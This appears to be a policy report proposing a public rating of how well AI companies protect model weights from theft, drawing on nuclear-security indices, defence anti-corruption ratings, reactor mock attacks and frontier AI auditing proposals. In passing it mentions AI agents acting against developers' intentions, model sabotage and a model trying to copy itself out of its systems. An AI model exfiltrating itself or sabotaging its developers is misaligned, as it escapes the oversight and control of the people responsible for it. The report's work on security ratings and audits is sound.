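| Quantities and sites | Copies of the model weights, places that hold them and people who can reach them | Partial, because the numbers matter but are rarely public |
| Security and control measures | Limits on access and copying, staff vetting, and tests by outsiders | Good, except that nobody can detect a theft by counting what is left |
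| Global norms | Voluntary commitments | Poor, because no treaty covers the subject |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | Outside audits and a duty to disclose thefts | Partial, because a company has no independent regulator of its own |
| Risk environment | None worth scoring | Poor, because companies in the same country would mostly get the same score |

The first category should be reported separately from the score, because in the NTI Index the number of American sites obscured how strict American rules were. A company that runs its best model in twenty data centres has more to guard than one that uses two, even if both guard each site equally well. Readers need to know how much a company has to guard and how well it guards it, and a combined score would hide both.

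The rating should give companies no credit for signing a voluntary commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only twelve companies had published such a protocol by December 2025.

### Ten questions and the documents that would answer them

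Each question is about the company's most capable model, whether or not the public can use it. The last column shows whether readers would be relying on the company's own word.

| Question | What earns the point | Whose word |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the company state how secure it is now? | A dated document that gives a level on RAND's scale, or something equally specific | Company |
| 2. Does it name the attackers it intends to stop? | A list that makes clear whether it covers insiders and foreign states | Company |
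| 3. Does it limit who can reach the model weights? | A rule stating which staff qualify and who approves their access | Company |
| 4. Does it limit how fast model weights can leave its systems? | A statement that a limit is in place, without the figure | Company |
| 5. Does it vet staff before giving them access? | A policy listing the checks and how often the company repeats them | Company |
| 6. Does it have a programme against insider threats? | A description that says who runs it and how staff report concerns | Company |
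| 7. Have outsiders tried to steal the model weights in the past year? | A statement by the testers, with the date and the systems they attacked | Outsider |
| 8. Has an auditor checked the systems that hold the model weights? | A certificate or letter whose scope includes those systems | Outsider |
| 9. Will the company tell the public about a theft? | A policy with a deadline | Company |
| 10. Do the same rules cover copies held by cloud providers and other partners? | A policy that says so | Company |

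Companies could already answer some of these questions. In the framework versions that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, Anthropic listed the attackers it meant to stop, including criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods. That would earn the second point. Meta promised to limit access to its high-risk models to "a core research team" without explaining who approves access, so it would narrowly miss the third.

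Many promises apply only to future models. Magic, a company that develops coding models, said it would adopt measures recommended by RAND if its models proved proficient at certain dangerous tasks. A promise like this should earn a point only once the company confirms that the condition has been met and the measures are in place. Otherwise a company could score well for security it has not built.

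A question is also useless for comparing companies if all of them pass it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of model weights in some form, so asking whether a framework mentions the subject would separate only Naver from the rest. Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they had joined a forum for sharing information, and all 16 got the point because they had joined the same government-run consortium.

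Two researchers should separately score each company, then publish the passage that supports each point so that readers can challenge it. They should also publish all ten answers. A company that lets hundreds of engineers copy its best model could still earn nine of the ten points, and its total of 90 would not show which point it missed.

### Two companies and three ways to treat silence

Suppose Company A documents seven of the ten measures and discloses that it lacks the other three, while Company B documents two and says nothing about the other eight.

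| Treatment of silence | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 70 | 20 |
| Leave silent items out | 70 | 100 |
| Report the range of possible scores | 70 | 20 to 100 |

Company A scores much higher than Company B if items a company doesn't discuss count as zero. If the rating leaves those items out, Company B scores higher, with a perfect 100, because it has both of the measures it chose to discuss. Leaving them out is the worst of the three methods, since any company could get 100 by disclosing only one measure it has in place.

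The range is the only result that doesn't depend on a guess about what Company B has kept secret. Company B has more measures than Company A if it has at least six of the eight undisclosed ones, and the same number if it has five. Someone who thinks each undisclosed measure has a 50 percent chance of existing would expect Company B to score 60, while someone who puts the chance at 80 percent would expect 84. The two companies' expected scores are equal at 62.5 percent, and nothing Company B has published shows whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

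Public information alone therefore cannot rank these two companies by security, though it can sometimes rank others. If Company C documented one measure, admitted lacking five and said nothing about four, its range would be 10 to 50, and it would rank below Company A even if it had all four of the measures it didn't mention.

Few companies are likely to be so frank. If Company A had not disclosed its three gaps, its range would have been 70 to 100, so its honesty lowered the highest score it could get. A fair table would print the counts behind the range so that readers could see that honesty.

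| Company | Documented by the company | Confirmed by an outsider | Admits it lacks | Nothing public | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 20 to 100 |

The table should list companies alphabetically, without ranks, and give the date on which researchers last checked each one. Readers can compare the documented measures to see which company gives the public more grounds for confidence, and Company A is well ahead on this. They can also see that the table doesn't show whose model is harder to steal.

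The ranges for real companies would probably be even less informative. If none of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied had admitted lacking a measure, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would get a range of 67 to 100 on the three questions about model weights. Google and Amazon would get 33 to 100, and the other eleven 0 to 100. All 16 ranges overlap, so they could not establish that any company was more secure than another.

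### Lessons from the Defence Companies Index

Transparency International's Defence Companies Index has already dealt with several of these problems. It rates the anti-corruption policies of 134 of the world's largest defence companies, using only what the companies themselves publish. Its researchers score each company 0, 1 or 2 on 56 questions, giving 0 where the company has published nothing relevant. They turn the total into a percentage and place the company in one of six equal bands, from A for 83.3% or more to F for less than 16.7%.

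Transparency International's *Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency 2020 Methods Paper* (2021) explains that grouping companies into bands reduces the effect of errors in individual scores. If one company scores 71 percent and another 73, both get a B. A ranking would make the difference look meaningful, even though it could easily come from a web page that a researcher missed.

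Even with bands, a single point can change a company's grade from a C, at 74 of the 112 possible points, to a B. Bands also don't solve the problem of undisclosed information. On this scale, Company A would get a B, while Company B could belong in any band from E to A.

With ten questions, three bands would be enough and six would be too many. The three bands would cover companies with up to three documented measures, four to six, and seven or more. The labels should describe how much the company has documented, because the evidence can't support a label like "high security".

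The defence index's researchers also remove questions that don't apply to a company from its total, which they can do for 20 of the 56 questions. Wang and colleagues instead gave full marks for watermarking to companies that made no audio or visual models, which helps explain why 14 of the 16 scored 100 percent on that commitment. An AI security rating should follow the defence index. For example, if a company lets anyone download the weights of all its models, the rating should drop the question of whether it limits how fast weights can leave its systems.

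Companies rated by the Defence Companies Index get four weeks to check their draft results. They can point out evidence that researchers missed or publish something new, but private information doesn't count. They see the final result two weeks before publication and can have a response printed beside it. In the 2020 edition, 44 percent of companies gave feedback (Linney, 2021, *Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency 2020 Key Findings*), a little lower than the share of governments that checked their drafts for NTI in 2023.

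NTI accepts private answers from governments, but a public-information rating of AI companies should not. Anyone could then repeat the scoring, and a company that wanted a better result would have to make more information public. Transparency International once compromised by publishing two bands for some companies, which resembles a range. For the first edition of its defence company rating, 34 companies supplied internal evidence. Transparency International UK's *Defence companies fail anti-corruption test* (2012) printed each company's actual band next to the band it would have received if that evidence had been public. The 2020 edition dropped internal evidence to encourage openness.

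The results of the defence index suggest that the most useful questions are about whether companies show that their policies work. Linney reports that 77 percent of companies showed evidence of a formal approach to fighting corruption, but only 34 percent published figures indicating that their internal investigations worked in practice, and 19 percent indicated that they measured whether their anti-bribery training was effective. The questions about outside tests and audits would probably separate AI companies in the same way.

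### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The main similarity between rating nuclear security and rating AI company security is that outsiders can check whether an organisation has promised a security measure, but usually not how well it works. A rule that two people must approve access to model weights is useful evidence for the same reason as a two-person rule at a plutonium store, but under either rule the second person may approve everything without looking.

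Nuclear operators must follow national rules, but an AI company can often rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. A company's promise is still better evidence of actual practice in one respect, because the company largely controls the systems its framework covers, while NTI has to infer from a national rule what many separate operators do.

The Future of Life Institute grades only nine AI companies, so researchers could read every relevant document and talk to each company about its draft rating. But nine companies are too few for useful statistics. NTI's correlations were already hard to interpret with 22 countries, and with nine companies, one unusual company could reverse the result. Any company that refused to cooperate would also leave a large gap.

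Without treaties, an AI rating lacks the evidence that is easiest to check and has to rely more on descriptions of security measures. But a ratified treaty is weak evidence of how well a particular building is protected, so the loss is smaller than it seems.

The comparison with nuclear security is weakest where it depends on counting what could be stolen. NTI's most solid sign of progress is a country giving up its nuclear material, which leaves nothing to steal. An AI rating would have no equivalent, because a company that deletes old copies of a model cannot easily prove that none remain. Known thefts would also be an even poorer check on an AI rating's scores than on NTI's, because copying can go unnoticed.

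Unreleased models are also hard to rate. Research groups publish estimates of secret plutonium stocks, but the public may not know that a company's most valuable model exists. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which they chose partly based on the company's public descriptions. The proposed questions also cover internal models, and a company could earn points by stating that its rules apply to all such models, without naming them.

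Companies sometimes let outsiders examine such models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. The exercise assessed the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' intentions, so it is not evidence that the models were secure against theft.

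AI companies change their practices much faster than governments change nuclear regulations. NTI can publish its index every two or three years without most of its answers going out of date. Transparency International took 16 months to complete the assessments for its defence index, and was still citing the resulting bands in December 2023, almost three years after publishing them. An AI company could train several new models and rewrite its framework in that time.

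Evidence collection for the latest AI Safety Index ended on 3 June 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), so a policy that a company adopted the following week could not affect its grade. Researchers running an AI security rating should update a company's answers whenever the company revises a relevant document, and review all the answers at least twice a year. They would also need to save copies of the documents, because companies often remove old ones from their websites. If the questions changed, researchers could use the copies to rescore earlier results, as NTI does.

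### Customers, investors and disclosure laws

Unlike governments, AI companies have commercial reasons to care about a rating. A bank choosing between two AI providers could ask why one documents seven security measures and the other only two. Large customers could also require some of the measures in their contracts, which would make a company's promise closer to a binding rule.

But most customers worry mainly about their own data. A bank may not suffer if a foreign intelligence service copies the model it uses, as long as the bank's records stay private. Governments are more likely to care about the model itself. RAND has outlined options for governing AI security, including a government-led programme to authorise AI developers for federal use and an industry consortium that certifies companies. Either would give companies a stronger reason to undergo the checks covered by questions 7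 and 8.

Investors have the most direct interest in preventing theft, because a stolen model could let a rival offer the same product without paying to develop it. But they can ask a company for information in private, so their interest won't necessarily lead it to tell the public anything.

Disclosure laws in California and elsewhere should help more, because they require companies to publish frameworks that researchers can score. Companies also already seem more willing to answer raters' questions than before. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in its winter 2025 edition.

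An AI company can also respond to a rating much faster than a government, and could publish its vetting policy within the four weeks allowed for checking a draft.

### Would publication help attackers?

Some security details would help a thief, and Wang and colleagues accept that disclosing everything about how model weights are protected could undermine that protection. The proposed questions avoid most of those details. A thief gains little from learning that a company limits how fast data can leave its systems, but knowing the exact limit could help the thief plan a theft slow enough to escape notice. Likewise, the defence index rarely requires companies to publish a full policy when a statement that it exists would do.

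Some evidence also suggests that companies can disclose more than they do. For each of the three questions that Wang and colleagues asked about model weights, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it. Those companies evidently judged the disclosure safe, and most others could probably have made a similar one.

The objection is much stronger for admitted gaps, as it is for gaps in published nuclear rules. Raters should therefore never press a company to admit a weakness it has not fixed, even though many ranges will stay wide without such admissions.

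A company that says it is at RAND's level 2 also reveals that a serious criminal group could probably get in. The most capable attackers can find this out for themselves, but publishing it might encourage less capable ones, so a company could reasonably wait until its security has improved before publishing its level. It would lose a point in the meantime, but the missing point would not be proof of poor security.

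### Would companies write for the score?

Companies would probably publish a security framework just to earn points, and it would not take them long. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for a company's framework, with spaces to fill in, and METR has placed it in the public domain. Such a template would be as useful to a company that only wanted the points as to a small company that wants to do the right thing.

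Between the 2012 and 2015 editions of the defence index, 42 companies rose by at least one band, according to Professional Security. Some may have built better systems to prevent corruption, and others may have described their existing systems more fully. A higher band could reflect either change, because researchers scored what the companies had published.

It would be good if companies made some of their public promises more specific to raise their scores, because specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones and riskier to make falsely. For example, if a company says it vets everyone with access to the model weights, any employee who has access but was never vetted will know the claim is false.

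The rating can limit the problem by giving points only for specific facts, unlike NTI's question, which gives points for the term "security culture". But eight of the ten questions rely on the company's word, so a dishonest company could score 80 without taking any of the security measures it claims. Only the questions about outside tests and audits would require it to let outsiders check its security. The table therefore lists confirmed measures in a separate column, which readers should check first when comparing companies with similar totals.

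## Adding confidential access without publishing the details

The answers to eight of the ten proposed questions about AI company security rely on the company's own statements. An outsider with access to its records, staff and computers could check those statements and publish a verdict without the details. Nuclear regulators and commercial auditors already do versions of this. The verdict's value depends on how much the outsider saw and whether the company could have blocked an unfavorable one.

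### Five degrees of access

Suppose an AI company requires two people to approve every copy of its model weights. How well an outsider can check this depends on what the company lets them see.

| Access | Mistake it can correct | What readers must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Crediting the company with a promise it never made | That the published rule exists in practice |
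| Private answers to a questionnaire | Treating a secret rule as a missing one | That the company answered honestly |
| Documents seen under a confidentiality agreement | Accepting a summary that makes the rule sound stricter than it is | That the company showed a fair selection |
| Interviews and site visits | Assuming that staff follow the rule | That the people and places seen were typical |
| Tests of the defences | Assuming that the rule would stop a thief | That the testers were as capable as real attackers, and that nothing has changed since |

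NTI uses the second degree when it asks governments to check their draft scores. A questionnaire is a good way to find rules that a government or company hasn't disclosed, but a poor way to expose false claims. For Company B, which said nothing about eight of the ten measures, private answers could replace a range of 20 to 100 with a single score, though that score would still depend on Company B answering truthfully.

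Confidential documents can include records as well as rules. An auditor might pick 60 copies of the weights at random from the company's logs and find two approvals for each. If one copy in 20 lacked an approval, all 60 would pass only about 5 percent of the time, so widespread carelessness is unlikely. But a thief needs only one copy, and if one in 1,000 lacked an approval, all 60 would still pass 94 percent of the time.

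The logs also cannot show whether the second person looked at the request before approving it. An engineer might admit in an interview that colleagues approve everything within seconds. A tester with an ordinary engineer's login might find something nobody thought to mention, such as a backup server that the rule doesn't cover.

Nobody outside the company can repeat a confidential test, so readers rely less on the company but more on the reviewer.

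### IPPAS missions

NTI does not inspect facilities for the Index, though it accepts that inspections would provide important "ground-truth" information. The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends foreign experts to collect some of this information.

A government invites a mission and agrees with the IAEA on its scope. The agency then assembles a team of specialists from several countries. Over roughly two weeks, they study the country's laws and regulations, interview officials and operators, and usually visit at least one facility. They compare what they find with the physical protection convention and IAEA guidance, then write a report with recommendations and examples of good practice. The report is confidential, and the government decides whether to publish any of it. The government can also invite a follow-up mission to review how it has acted on the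 recommendations.

This is the fourth degree of access. The experts can discover when a site's practice differs from its rules, which NTI's researchers cannot do. But the experts come as advisers and do not stage an attack to see whether the guards would stop it.

The Index gives credit for these missions without access to the experts' findings. The 2023 edition scored them from 0 to 5, and under its weights a recent mission with nothing published added about 0.9 points to a country's total in the main theft ranking. Publishing a summary added another 0.3.

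The credit is reasonable as a measure of openness, although the government may not have fixed the weaknesses the experts found. A published summary is only slightly better evidence, because governments can choose what to include and are more likely to publish a flattering one.

A government could publish more without helping an attacker, for example by stating that a mission made 14 recommendations and that a follow-up team found the government had carried out 11. Readers would learn that outsiders had confirmed some progress, but not which three weaknesses remained. The numbers would be more informative than the date of a visit, though they would be a poor way to compare countries, since a strict team makes more recommendations than a lenient one.

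### Mock attacks at American reactors

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the fifth degree of access. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires it to test security at nuclear power plants with mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. Using simulated weapons, the attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's own guards try to stop them with simulated weapons too. Plant staff know roughly when the attack will come, because live guards must keep protecting the site during the exercise. The guards being tested are therefore probably more alert than on an ordinary night.

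The same law requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year in classified and unclassified versions. The public totals, such as the 64 findings of 2025, cover all security inspections, so they do not show how often the mock attackers won. The NRC also withholds the details of each finding because a real attacker could use them to decide what to try.

Members of Congress with the right clearance can compare the public totals with the classified report, so the public does not have to rely on the NRC alone. It still has to trust that someone in Congress reads the classified report and would object if the public one were misleading. An AI auditor could similarly give a regulator a full report and everyone else a short one.

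The exercises also show the risk of relying on a test that the authorities can cancel. The NRC plans to stop leading the mock attacks itself. After that, a public statement that a plant "passed" could refer to a test that its owner designed.

### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates cover

Many technology companies already pay outsiders to examine their security. The two best-known results are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates.

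An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company being examined describes a system and the controls that protect it, and the firm gives an opinion on them. The report always covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the firm's tests and any failures.

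A Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence than a published policy. But companies usually show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public may learn only that it exists. The company also chooses which system the report covers.

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a working process for identifying information security risks, choosing controls and reviewing the results. A certification body audits this process, typically every three years with shorter checks in between. The organisation also records which of the standard's controls it uses and why it leaves out others. Two companies with the same certificate can have very different controls because they judged their risks differently.

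Both documents are good evidence that someone has checked for ordinary carelessness, provided that the scope includes the right computers. Neither establishes that a company could stop a particular kind of attacker. A company could earn both and still be at level 2 on RAND's scale, vulnerable to a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled engineer.

Auditors have begun to add tests made for AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an offering from the AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting is useful because AI products change quickly. But tests of an agent's behavior don't show whether a thief could copy the model behind it.

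### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for giving auditors deeper access. Auditors would verify what leading AI companies claim about safety and security, and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The scope includes theft of model weights, research and customer data, as well as sabotage of AI systems. It also covers models that a company uses only internally.

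They define four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months; use of the model, some internal documents and a few interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; many internal documents, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
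| 3: high | Years; any system, document or member of staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but they thought both might become feasible in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

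Level 1 would contribute little to a rating of AI company security, because it mostly involves testing a model through the kind of interface customers use, and the auditor accepts much of what the company says. Level 2 is the first level at which the auditor could be expected to find failures in basic security controls, or a rule that staff ignore in the areas examined. It should be the minimum for protecting model weights.

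These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's five security levels. RAND's scale describes which attackers a company could stop, while Brundage and colleagues' scale describes how sure the auditor is. An auditor could have high assurance that a company's security is very poor. A useful verdict needs both ratings, such as "RAND level 3, with moderate assurance".

Money should not be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost about 1.3 percent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, and newer models probably cost much more. A better objection is that auditors would become insiders. A firm that knew the weaknesses of four leading AI companies would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, to a few auditors under strict confidentiality agreements, a method with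 a long record in other industries. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This is less reassuring, because auditors would need some way of knowing that the summary had left nothing out.

Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain work if companies adopted the proposal, which is a reason to be careful with its claims about how much auditing is needed, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

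According to Brundage and colleagues, auditing of this kind did not yet exist in December 2025. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at level 1. That review did not assess whether someone could steal the models. No leading AI company appears to have published a full outside audit of how well it protects its model weights.

### The White House auditors

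Six companies will soon have outside auditors of some kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee at each company review its compliance by 31 January.

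These deadlines commit the companies to less than they might seem to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

The scope is mainly the behaviour of AI models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they act as intended, including risks from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems. The auditor assesses whether these controls work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's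 task as "to monitor model safety".

None of these reported terms mentions protecting model weights from theft. An auditor might examine some defences against theft anyway, since a limit on how fast data can leave would hinder both a spy and a model trying to copy itself. But a company could meet the commitment with an audit that ignored bribery, staff vetting and stolen passwords.

The reported terms also don't require anyone to publish the results. The auditors report to the board committee, whose job is to see that the company fixes what they find. This arrangement could improve safety without telling the public anything. A company would earn no points in the proposed rating just for hiring an auditor, because the rating requires a certificate or letter from the auditor.

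The administration has kept related standards secret before. In August 2026 it declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models, which it had reviewed with several developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Two months earlier the government had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available. Outsiders could infer that officials were eventually satisfied but could not tell what standard the officials had used.

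### Choosing and paying the auditor

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose financial auditors failed catastrophically, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so an audit firm that specialised in them would also depend on a few large clients.

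A company can also hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report. If each auditor has a 20 percent chance of giving a favourable report to a company with poor security, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, hiring three raises the company's chance of getting at least one favourable report to about 49 percent. Readers would not know that the other reports existed.

Ideally, a regulator or an industry body would assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. At their third level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditors. At lower levels they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period before staff can move between auditors and AI companies. These measures are weaker but could begin sooner.

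Desai argues that the White House accord has a large gap because it does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might be asked to judge controls it helped a company design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits, and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work, but the point about firms judging their own designs is still sound.

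### Scope, age and what the auditor did not see

Readers can mistake a favourable verdict on a narrow question for one on the whole company. If an auditor examines only the service that customers use, readers need to know that the research computers were left out. The published scope should state which models and kinds of site the audit covered, and whether it included copies held by cloud providers. The auditor should also be free to widen the scope after finding something worrying. Otherwise a company could keep its weakest system out of the audit by not mentioning it at the start.

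Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, and want it to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Different evidence could have different expiry dates. An auditor's view of how a company vets staff might remain useful for a year, while a test of its network might need repeating after a move to a new data centre. A published verdict should therefore state when the work was done, when the verdict expires and which events would end it sooner.

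A list of what the auditor did not see is just as important. The public often believes a clean financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AI auditor could reduce this misunderstanding by stating, for example, that nobody tested whether staff would accept bribes. The list should distinguish between what the auditor chose to leave out and what the company refused to show. Readers should know about a refusal, even though it doesn't prove there is a weakness.

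### Publishing a failure

If a company can block a bad report, a good report is much weaker evidence. The auditor therefore needs a contractual right to publish its verdict, whatever it is. The company and auditor should also announce the audit before it begins, so that readers notice if no result appears.

The company should still have a chance to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. Someone else should settle disputes about what is too dangerous to publish, so that the company can't use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. A government security agency could settle them, though it might also prefer secrecy.

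Publishing a failure immediately could be dangerous. If an auditor found that any engineer could copy the weights unnoticed, even a vague public warning might encourage someone to try. The auditor could tell the company and the government at once and give the company a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to fix the problem. It would then publish the verdict without the method of attack, whether or not the company had fixed the problem. If the company could delay publication until it had fixed everything, it might never let the auditor publish.

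### A sample public statement

An auditor who had examined Company B could meet these conditions in one paragraph:

> Between 1 March and 31 May 2027, the auditor examined how Company B protects the weights of its most capable models, including those it has not released. An industry body chose the auditor and paid for the work from a common fund. The auditor has done no other work for Company B in the past three years. The auditor read security rules and access logs, interviewed 24 staff, visited two of the four sites that hold the weights, and spent six weeks trying to copy the weights, both from outside and with an ordinary engineer's access. The auditor concludes with moderate assurance that the defences at those two sites could probably stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, but not a leading intelligence agency (RAND level 3). The auditor also found one serious weakness, which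 Company B fixed and the auditor retested. The auditor chose not to test whether staff would accept bribes, and Company B refused access to copies held by one cloud provider. This verdict expires on 30 November 2027, or sooner if Company B moves the weights or discovers a break-in. Company B could correct errors and ask an independent government reviewer to remove details useful to attackers, but it could not change or block the verdict.

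A reader would learn far more from this paragraph than from Company B's public documents, which covered only two of the ten measures. But the verdict applies to only two sites, and a thief could choose one of the others. The statement gives the number of sites the auditor did not visit but not their locations, because a list would show an attacker where nobody had checked.
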